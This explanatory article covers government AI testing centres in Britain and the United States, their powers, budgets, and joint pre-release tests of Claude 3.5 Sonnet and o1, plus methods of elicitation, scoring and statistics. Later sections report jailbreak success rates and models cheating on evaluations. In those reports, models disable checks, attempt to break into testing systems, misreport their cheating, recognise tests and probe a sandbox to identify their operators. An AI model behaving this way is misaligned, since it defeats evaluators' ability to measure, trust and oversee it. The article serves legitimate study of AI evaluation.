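# Government centres for AI standards and evaluation

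## What government AI testing centres are

Government AI testing centres are small technical bodies that test the most capable AI models on behalf of a state, often before the models are released to the public. They also develop testing methods, write guidelines for the companies that build the models, and report their findings to ministers and agencies. Britain and the United States opened the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. Most of these centres cannot force a company to do anything.

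The British centre, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as the Commerce Department shifted the centre's work towards national security. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026, when the White House told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence".

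An "SI system" on a NIST page from late 2026 is an AI system. President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports and websites. "Superintelligence" usually refers to a theoretical machine that surpasses human intellect in every domain, as Business Today explains in *'AI is like fake news'* (2026), but the order applies the word to existing technology. Its definition covers the same systems as the older legal term, as shown in the full text printed in Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Military guidance on the order does not change the rules on security, privacy and procurement, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

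### What the staff do

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre's official page, describes its duties. The staff write guidelines on measuring and securing AI systems and help industry draft voluntary standards. They sign agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They compare American systems with those of adversaries, search foreign systems for backdoors and covert influence, and develop test methods with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. NIST also expects the centre to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which is trade diplomacy and an odd task for a neutral tester.

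Britain's AI Security Institute has a broader research programme. It studies how AI might be used in cyber attacks or to sway opinion, whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how people could keep control of one that did not, and how society can withstand the spread of the technology. The institute tests models before and after release, gives away many of its testing tools, including Inspect, and has more than £15 million for research grants.

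The US centre's recent work is varied. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. NIST AI 800-3, a paper on statistics, argues that test results are sounder when evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. NIST has also announced key practices for handling incidents that occur while a developer trains or tests a model. Under an agreement that NIST announced in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, the centre helps the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, evaluate models for a platform that other agencies use.

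*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) makes a useful comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. An AI testing centre runs the equivalent of crash tests on AI models and sometimes publishes the results. It does not prescribe standards, and developers decide whether to give it their models.

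### Models, tests and agreements

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so one from two years ago may be unremarkable now. NIST uses "frontier" to mean leading-edge and sets no test score as the boundary. US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold.

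A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers often use a version whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. They also have to find the prompts, tools and amount of computing power that bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. If the model still fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have tried the right approach, and they cannot tell which from the score alone.

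A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute studies this separately from capability. Its cyber misuse research examines how much AI can help an attacker, and its safeguards research examines how well current protections stop one. The results can differ widely. One model may be able to break into a company network but refuse nearly every request to do so, while another refuses nothing but is too weak to do serious harm. The capability result matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its protections.

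*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the UK institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The finding seems to be about safeguards, and it does not mean that every one of those models could do catastrophic harm.

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model, while the developer can still strengthen a filter, limit access or postpone the launch. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, because the model exists only on the developer's machines. Published open-weight models can be tested without that cooperation. The US centre could assess GLM-5.2, for example, because the Chinese company Z.ai had released it for download in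 June 2026.

Governments mostly get early access to AI models through voluntary memorandums, under which developers let a public body test their models. In 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers benefit by learning about problems they can fix. Davies, a computer scientist at the UK institute, told The Star that companies try to fix the problems his colleagues report and then explain what they did. The testing depends on both sides' willingness, since a company can ignore a finding or decline to take part.

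### Who can require a test, and who can stop a release

Four kinds of public body deal with frontier models, and their powers differ widely. News reports often confuse them, especially in the United States, where a testing laboratory is part of a department that can block sales.

A measurement institute such as NIST works out how to measure things and publishes methods that others may adopt. It cannot require a test or stop a release. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 Transformer article, says that neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally obliged to listen to the US centre. The UK institute is a research organisation inside a science ministry rather than a measurement agency, but it is in the same position. Transformer judges that it still has more influence across government than the US centre, partly because of its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade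 Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

A commerce department promotes business and decides what companies may supply abroad. Its strongest power over AI is the export control, a rule that restricts the supply of a product or technology to foreign users. The US Commerce Department used it in 2026 against Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic. An export control doesn't allow the department to order a test, and it is legally narrower than a ban on release. But it can have nearly the same effect as a ban, since Transformer reports that one model went offline. The US testing centre is part of the Commerce Department and seems to have tested that model only days earlier, but by the same account its results had little influence on the decision.

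Security agencies bring classified knowledge of what attackers can do. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered frontier models. Other officials, including the head of the domestic cybersecurity agency, have a right to give their views. The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations selected for early use. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the NSA can designate a model as covered but cannot use the order to demand a test or forbid a launch.

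Only a regulator has both powers as part of its ordinary work. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and seek fines. Even in the EU, a developer does not need a licence before releasing a model.

A government can influence when a model is released even without formal power to approve it. Transformer counts the delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 among the Trump administration's decisions, although the June 2026 order creates no approval procedure. A company that sells to the government and fears export controls has reasons to wait when the White House asks it to.

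### Budgets and staff

The table's figures for Japan, Singapore and India are rough. They come from veda.ng, a personal website that relies on public write-ups. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Body | Parent body | Founded | Legal power over developers | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | NIST, Department of Commerce | November 2023 | None | $10m, or about $15m in 2026 with temporary money | About 30 (estimate) |
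| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | None | £66m | More than 100 |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | Can evaluate models, require restrictions and seek fines | – | About 125 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | February 2024 | None | – | About 23 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with Nanyang Technological University | 2024 | None | S$10m | – |
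| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | January 2025 (announced) | None | – | – |

The EU office's staff write and enforce rules as well as evaluate models, so their number does not measure testing capacity. The US figure of about 30 staff is an estimate inferred from two reports. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, and The Star puts the UK institute's staff at roughly 100. The estimate could be off by a fair margin, because the UK institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams.

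Published figures for the US centre's budget appear to conflict. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. In July, Transformer had put the US budget for the year at about $15 million and the UK budget at almost six times that.

Both are right because they include different funding. The $10 million is the annual appropriation from Congress. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* shows that the statement accompanying the 2026 spending bill sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million is for the US centre. NIST received $1.85 billion in total, so the centre's share is about 0.5 per cent. Transformer also counts $5 million a year from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies'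 technology, by spreading $10 million over two years.

The fund made the award in July 2024, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. Transformer describes it as a loan, while Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called it a one-time grant in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Either way, it is not permanent income, so $10 million is the better figure for what the centre can count on. Congress had set the same $10 million ceiling in 2024, the institute's first year.

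UK AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86 million, between eight and nine times the American appropriation and a little under six times the larger American figure.

Whether $10 million is too little depends on what the government wants the centre to do. The think tank IFP estimated that the US centre's existing tasks would cost up to $84 million, including computing, contractors and support staff. That total includes $24.6 million for evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for continuous monitoring and testing of new models. IFP wants the centre to have more resources, and no agency has adopted its estimate as a budget.

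## 2023 and 2024: the first institutes and the first agreements to test unreleased models

The British institute grew out of a smaller team, the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in April 2023. It was to become the first group inside a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, told a House of Lords committee that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become an institute with a more permanent structure. The institute launched on 2 November, the last day of Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including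 the United States and China, agreed that AI "poses significant risks".

Hogarth stayed on as chair. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first task was to find a way to test the powerful models that officials expected in 2024 before they went on sale. The taskforce had also looked for uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen British AI capabilities. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that those jobs stayed in the ministry so the institute could concentrate on safety research and testing.

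*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, explains why ministers wanted the government to test models itself. Most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some national security tests also need secret knowledge that only governments have. The paper lists four areas for early tests: capabilities that criminals or weapon-makers could use, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.

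Ministers also decided that the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The paper acknowledges that evaluations may not find the full extent of what a model can do, which is a good reason not to issue safety certificates. The staff was small at first, with two dozen researchers in February 2024, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024).

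### Executive Order 14110 and the choice of NIST

On 30 October 2023, three days before the British launch, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could also do serious harm, to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their protection of the trained parameters, and the results of their own safety tests. They did not have to give the government a model to test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

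Within the Commerce Department, NIST also had to write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, it had to help make testing environments available. NIST counts five products from this work. Four are documents, on the misuse of dual-use models, the risks of generative AI, threats to training data and international standards. The fifth is Dioptra, open-source software for testing how models respond to attacks.

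The White House announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST soon after the order, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported at the time. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised it would work "in lockstep" with the British one.

Officials said little about why they chose a measurement agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* mentions the agency's more than 120 years of work on measurement and standards. There were probably practical reasons too. The executive order had already given NIST the job of writing test guidelines, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models for a regulator to enforce. Companies may also be more willing to show an unfinished product to a body that cannot punish them for what it finds. The British institute had no power to stop releases, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and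 Google DeepMind all welcomed it on the day it opened. The drawback is that a tester without legal powers can examine an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

### Access to unreleased models

UK AISI reported early in 2024 that it had begun testing advanced systems before release. But its first published results, in May, came from models that were already available to the public, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Staff had tested these models in April for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the strength of their safeguards and their ability to act autonomously.

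In June 2024 Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and stated in its model card, a short report on the model, that the UK institute had tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US institute. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argues that the testers probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and because it described the techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal. This is an inference from what Anthropic left out, so it is weak evidence about that test. The underlying worry is still sound, because users have more time than testers and may later find better techniques.

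The US institute had no formal agreement with any developer for its first nine months. On 29 August 2024 it announced memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute and its British counterpart planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

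The memorandums were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In its announcement, NIST mentioned no minimum testing period, no deadline for handing over a model and no duty to act on the findings. A company could have provided a model days before launch, read the results and released the model unchanged without breaking any announced term.

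The agreements went further than the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies had made to the Biden administration, because they let government staff examine the models themselves, as FedScoop noted. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) linked them to a growing push for rules against catastrophic AI risks, including a controversial bill in California. SC Media quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it was important that pre-release testing "happens at the national level". He may have had the California bill in mind. Both partnerships were still running in May 2026 under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

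### The first joint test: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first joint test followed within two months and examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The two institutes ran separate tests in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and tried to get past the model's safeguards. They compared it with the June version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

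The table shows the main results alongside those for OpenAI's o1, which the institutes tested next. Most figures are shares of tasks solved. In the row on improving machine-learning models, 0 per cent means no improvement and 100 per cent means matching the best human result. The best comparison model differs from row to row. All of these models are now old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

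| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
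| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the cyber rows, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Most tasks ask the model to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by breaking into a practice system. The UK institute's experts graded their tasks by the skill a person would need. On their scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

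Many of the gaps in the table are small. The UK institute had only 14 tasks at apprentice level, so Claude's lead of 36 to 29 per cent means five tasks solved rather than four. On the US cyber challenges, the difference between Claude and the best comparison model was smaller than the measurement error. The US institute also found no statistically significant improvement over the older Claude in machine-learning work, although the newer model scored 57 per cent and the older one 48.

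The UK staff also gave the model hints on tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it needed. One task required the model to exploit three weaknesses in a system. Claude consistently found two of them, but even with more hints it showed no sign of managing the hardest part, a cryptographic attack. On another task, the model could not write a working attack even when the staff supplied the correct strategy and an outline of the code. These results show where the model got stuck, which a percentage score alone would not.

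In biology, only the US institute published results. It used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection on practical laboratory research. Claude did much worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, cloning and scientific figures, and about as well on tables of data. With software tools for handling DNA and protein sequences, it slightly outperformed the experts on sequence questions. The experts had also been allowed tools for those questions, so testing the model without them would have understated what a user could do with it.

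The safeguards performed badly. The UK institute tested the upgraded Claude with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) that its staff had tuned on the older version and left unchanged. On a public set of harmful requests, the upgraded model complied with 77.8 per cent on the first attempt and with 97.8 per cent at least once within five attempts. A simple template attack raised the model's compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9 to 84.4 per cent. The US institute found that variants of public jailbreaks worked on most harmful requests in every category it tried. Both institutes said this matched earlier research on other models, so the weakness was not unique to Anthropic.

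The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) lists several factors that could have distorted the results. The testing period was short, and the staff had adjusted their tools mainly for the two versions of Claude, which makes the comparison with OpenAI's models unreliable. They spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a well-funded user might have got more out of the model. Fixing two technical faults in the UK cyber tests raised the scores, and the UK staff thought further improvements might be possible. Some of the software tasks did not run the intended number of times. Other tasks were public, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. Claude did slightly worse on private cyber tasks, which is consistent with that possibility, but there were too few tasks to tell.

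### The second joint test: o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. The institutes had tested an early version in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. They did not test safeguards this time, and the version they had did not yet contain all the protections planned for the public release. They compared it with the same models as before, plus the upgraded Claude.

The institutes found o1 roughly level with the other models except in cryptography, where it did better. It solved 18 of the 40 US cyber challenges, against 14 for the best comparison model. The margins of error overlap, but they mostly reflect how the scores might change with a different set of challenges. o1 solved every one of the 40 that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, though the first human team to solve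 it had needed 42 minutes. These results make o1's lead in cryptography more convincing than its lead in the overall scores, at least for challenges of this kind. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes o1's performance in biology as generally comparable to that of the best of the other models. Tools improved its answers, especially on DNA and protein sequences.

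The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives o1's score on the UK's apprentice-level cyber tasks as 46 per cent in the summary and 36 per cent in the detailed results. The table above uses 36 per cent because NIST's overview also gives that figure. There were 13 tasks at this level, so the two scores differ by about one task. The upgraded Claude's score rose from 36 per cent in the November report to 46 per cent in the December report, where it was only a comparison model. Those percentages are consistent with five tasks out of 14 and then six out of 13. Ranking models on this row would therefore mean ranking them on a difference of one or two tasks.

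A larger problem was that the early o1 often made mistakes when calling software tools or formatting its answers. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. The UK institute said it had not had enough time to establish the upper limit of the model's cyber abilities. A low score may therefore reflect faults in the early version, which was different from the one about to be released to the public.

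### Whether the tests affected the releases

The institutes did not claim in either case to have influenced a release. They gave their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before the launches, so the companies could have acted on them, but the published results do not describe any change either company made in response. Both technical reports also warn readers not to treat the findings as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release".

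The public saw the results only after the models were released. NIST published the Claude findings on 19 November, four weeks after the release, and the o1 findings on 18 December, 13 days after. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), available on launch day, mentions that both institutes had tested the model but leaves out their results.

The tests may have had unrecorded effects. For instance, a company might have strengthened a filter after seeing the jailbreak results. But Anthropic released a model whose safeguards, in the version tested, both institutes could routinely get past. Neither institute had the power to prevent the release, and neither had publicly recommended preventing it. The two exercises showed that companies would let governments test models before release, but they are poor evidence that such tests changed what the companies released.

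### The TRAINS Taskforce

The US institute could not test for every danger alone, because much of the necessary knowledge was in security agencies and nuclear laboratories. On 20 November 2024, just before a meeting of the new international network of safety institutes, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The first members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

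- the Pentagon, with its AI office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA);
- the government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health.

The members were to jointly develop tests, assess risks and carry out simulated attacks. Their subjects ranged from nuclear, chemical and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The US institute chaired the group, which put a civilian measurement agency in charge of members that included the Pentagon and the NSA.

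Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* explains that the taskforce was a way of carrying out the National Security Memorandum that the White House had issued in October. The memorandum also best explains the civilian chair, because it made the US institute the main contact for companies on testing frontier models and reducing their risks. It also told the institute to coordinate with other agencies on classified tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and to test at least two frontier models before release.

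Because the institute chaired the group, a developer could deal with one civilian office, which brought in specialists from elsewhere in government. Companies with customers abroad probably also found it easier to give an unreleased model to NIST than directly to the NSA. But the institute depended on the other members for much of the expertise and equipment, and NIST's announcement does not mention any power to make them contribute.

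In the o1 test, for example, specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the model's attempts at the cyber challenges and judged how difficult and realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

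## How a government test of an unreleased model is carried out

A government test of an unreleased model starts with an agreement and ends with a report to the developer and sometimes a publication. In between, the testers get access to the model, choose tasks, look for the set-up in which the model does best, and score its attempts. Decisions at each step affect what the result can show.

### The agreement and the access

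The voluntary agreements the US centre announced in May 2026 support testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An agreement does not guarantee access to every model. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's pre-release testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports, although it had given the institute earlier systems at several stages of development.

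The developer and the testers must also agree on which kinds of access the testers will get. A single test may use several kinds, and the table shows what testers can learn from each.

| Access | What testers can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, all safeguards on | What an ordinary user can get from the model | Whether refusals hide an ability |
| Version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Whether users of the released product could reach that ability |
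| The model's reasoning text | How the model approached a task | What the text leaves out |
| Internal details of the safeguards | Which protections fail, and where | How easily an outsider would find the same weakness |
| Classified setting | Whether the model can help with tasks whose details are secret | Whether independent experts would agree, since they cannot check |

In its cyber tests, the AI Security Institute gives models internet access and switches off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to find out what a capable attacker could achieve.

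Testing the safeguards requires a different kind of access. Anthropic gave government testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with live scores from the filters and documents on how the safeguards worked, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI let UK AISI see the reasoning text of its internal safety monitors and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). This access helps testers find weaknesses faster, but real attackers don't have it and would find some of those weaknesses much harder to discover.

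### Choosing the tasks

The cheapest test is a question set, a list of questions with known answers. The US institute used one called LAB-Bench in its 2024 biology tests. A question set can cover a subject quickly, but a model that answers questions about laboratory work may still be unable to plan or carry out an experiment.

In an agent task, the model gets software tools and works step by step until it succeeds or reaches a limit. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model has to repair real faults from the history of open-source programs. This shows whether the model can use what it knows, notice errors and recover from them. The result also depends on the tools and instructions that the testers supply.

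A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the model must link many steps into one attack. The UK institute's range "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. A range is closer to a real attack than a single puzzle is, but if a model gets stuck early, the testers learn little about how it would have handled the later steps.

Some of a model's effects can only be measured in studies with people. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes the institute's large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which the journal *Science* published in December 2025. The institute has also run a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. Recruiting participants takes time, so these studies are probably the hardest to complete before a release.

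Experts can add to any of these tests by watching the model work, which NIST calls "qualitative probing". A scientific expert reviewed o1 this way in the joint test. An expert's judgement is harder to reproduce than a score, but the expert may notice a dangerous skill that none of the tasks cover.

### Getting the model's best performance

Once the tasks are ready, testers begin elicitation, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a problem into parts, give it a command line, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. They can also build a scaffold, a program that guides the model through repeated rounds of work, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. Such techniques can improve performance as much as a five-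 to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

The institute's protocol is a checklist for elicitation. Staff set a baseline, run a pilot study and fix obvious failures before they draw conclusions. They record both failed and successful experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them. UK AISI still describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and methods that work for one model often don't transfer to another.

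The computing budget can greatly affect the results of a test. Testers usually count it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI and Irregular, which also runs cyber evaluations of AI models, gave recent models far larger budgets than usual. The models solved about 8 per cent of the UK tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

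A small token budget lowers performance most on long tasks, because models need more tokens for work that takes people longer. No model that the UK institute tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* also estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models can complete, with 80 per cent reliability, cyber tasks that take people about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. A policymaker who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate these models.

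UK AISI addresses weak elicitation by reporting a curve of success against token budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more tokens would probably not help, as happened with every model on HealthBench, a set of health-related tasks. This works well for budgets, but an untried prompt or tool could still raise the score. It also costs more. The UK cyber runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, which is cheap for one run, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks, each run many times.

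### Scoring and cheating

Computers do most of the scoring. A program checks whether the model found the hidden flag or whether repaired software passes its tests, and another AI model often grades written answers. In the o1 test, a person who knew the correct answers checked those grades. The international network of government AI institutes has published guidance on designing, running and debugging automated tests (NAAIMES, 2026), and NIST has drafted its own (AI 800-2).

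A pass rate can be a misleading measure of a model's ability even when the grading is correct, because a model may fail when a tool breaks or when it refuses to take part. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how UK AISI staff looked for such problems in 6,390 transcripts, the full records of what models did during tests. They found both refusals and faulty tool use.

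Cheating can cause the opposite error, making a model look more capable than it is. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US centre, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. They searched the centre's old transcripts and found that some models had looked up solutions online. Others had disabled the checks in a coding task or crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness in it.

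Models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of the records from Cybench, a public set of cyber challenges, and in at least 4.8 per cent of those from an internal test of known software weaknesses. The higher rate is large enough to change the ranking of two similar models.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. Every model in the study made such attempts on the institute's cyber tasks, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. UK AISI concludes that training methods probably matter as well as capability.

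In one case, staff had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert. The attempt caused no damage but could have succeeded against weaker systems.

Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable way to check for cheating. When UK AISI asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning text often did not mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

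Both centres therefore examine the transcripts. An AI monitor can search thousands of them for suspicious actions, and people can review what it finds. Hamin and Edelman also recommend closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the task. UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and believes that none of those results involved successful cheating. This is a reasonable basis for trusting the scores, though the institute acknowledges that its checks can miss cases and may become less effective as models improve. The review also takes time, and the centres have little of it before a launch.

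### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. This matters most when testers want to know how a model tends to behave, for example whether it would sabotage its user's work. It could also lower capability scores if a model deliberately did badly.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company, where the models worked as research assistants and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could distinguish test scenarios from real use when the researchers asked them to.

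The best response so far to models recognising tests is to make the tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute took anonymous tasks from its own staff's use of a coding assistant and ran summaries of them through the simulation. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often in this set-up than in Petri, the open-source testing framework it is based on. This makes the absence of sabotage more convincing but not conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

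A test is also hard to keep realistic when the model can explore its surroundings. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

### What ten runs can show

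Models do not give the same result every time, so testers repeat a task and count the successes. Suppose one model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and another in 6 of 10, figures that come from the UK institute's cyber-range tests. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a model's true success rate, meaning the share of successes it would have over very many runs:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

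Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the formula gives 35.6 per cent plus or minus 24.8 points, or about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 in 10, it gives 57.2 per cent plus or minus 26.0 points, or about 31 to 83 per cent. The ranges overlap widely, so the models could be equally good even though the second succeeded twice as often.

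Two models can differ even when their ranges overlap, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference between them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results (2026)* recommends this for AI tests in general. Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals, gives an interval of minus 12 to plus 60 percentage points for the second model's advantage here. Chance alone could easily produce the observed gap, since a random division of these nine successes and eleven failures between the two models would be at least this uneven about 37 per cent of the time.

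More runs would narrow the intervals. With 40 runs each and the same success rates, they would be about 18 to 45 per cent and 45 to 74 per cent. They would still just overlap, but the interval for the difference would be about 8 to 48 percentage points. Because that range excludes zero, the testers would have good evidence that the second model was better at the task.

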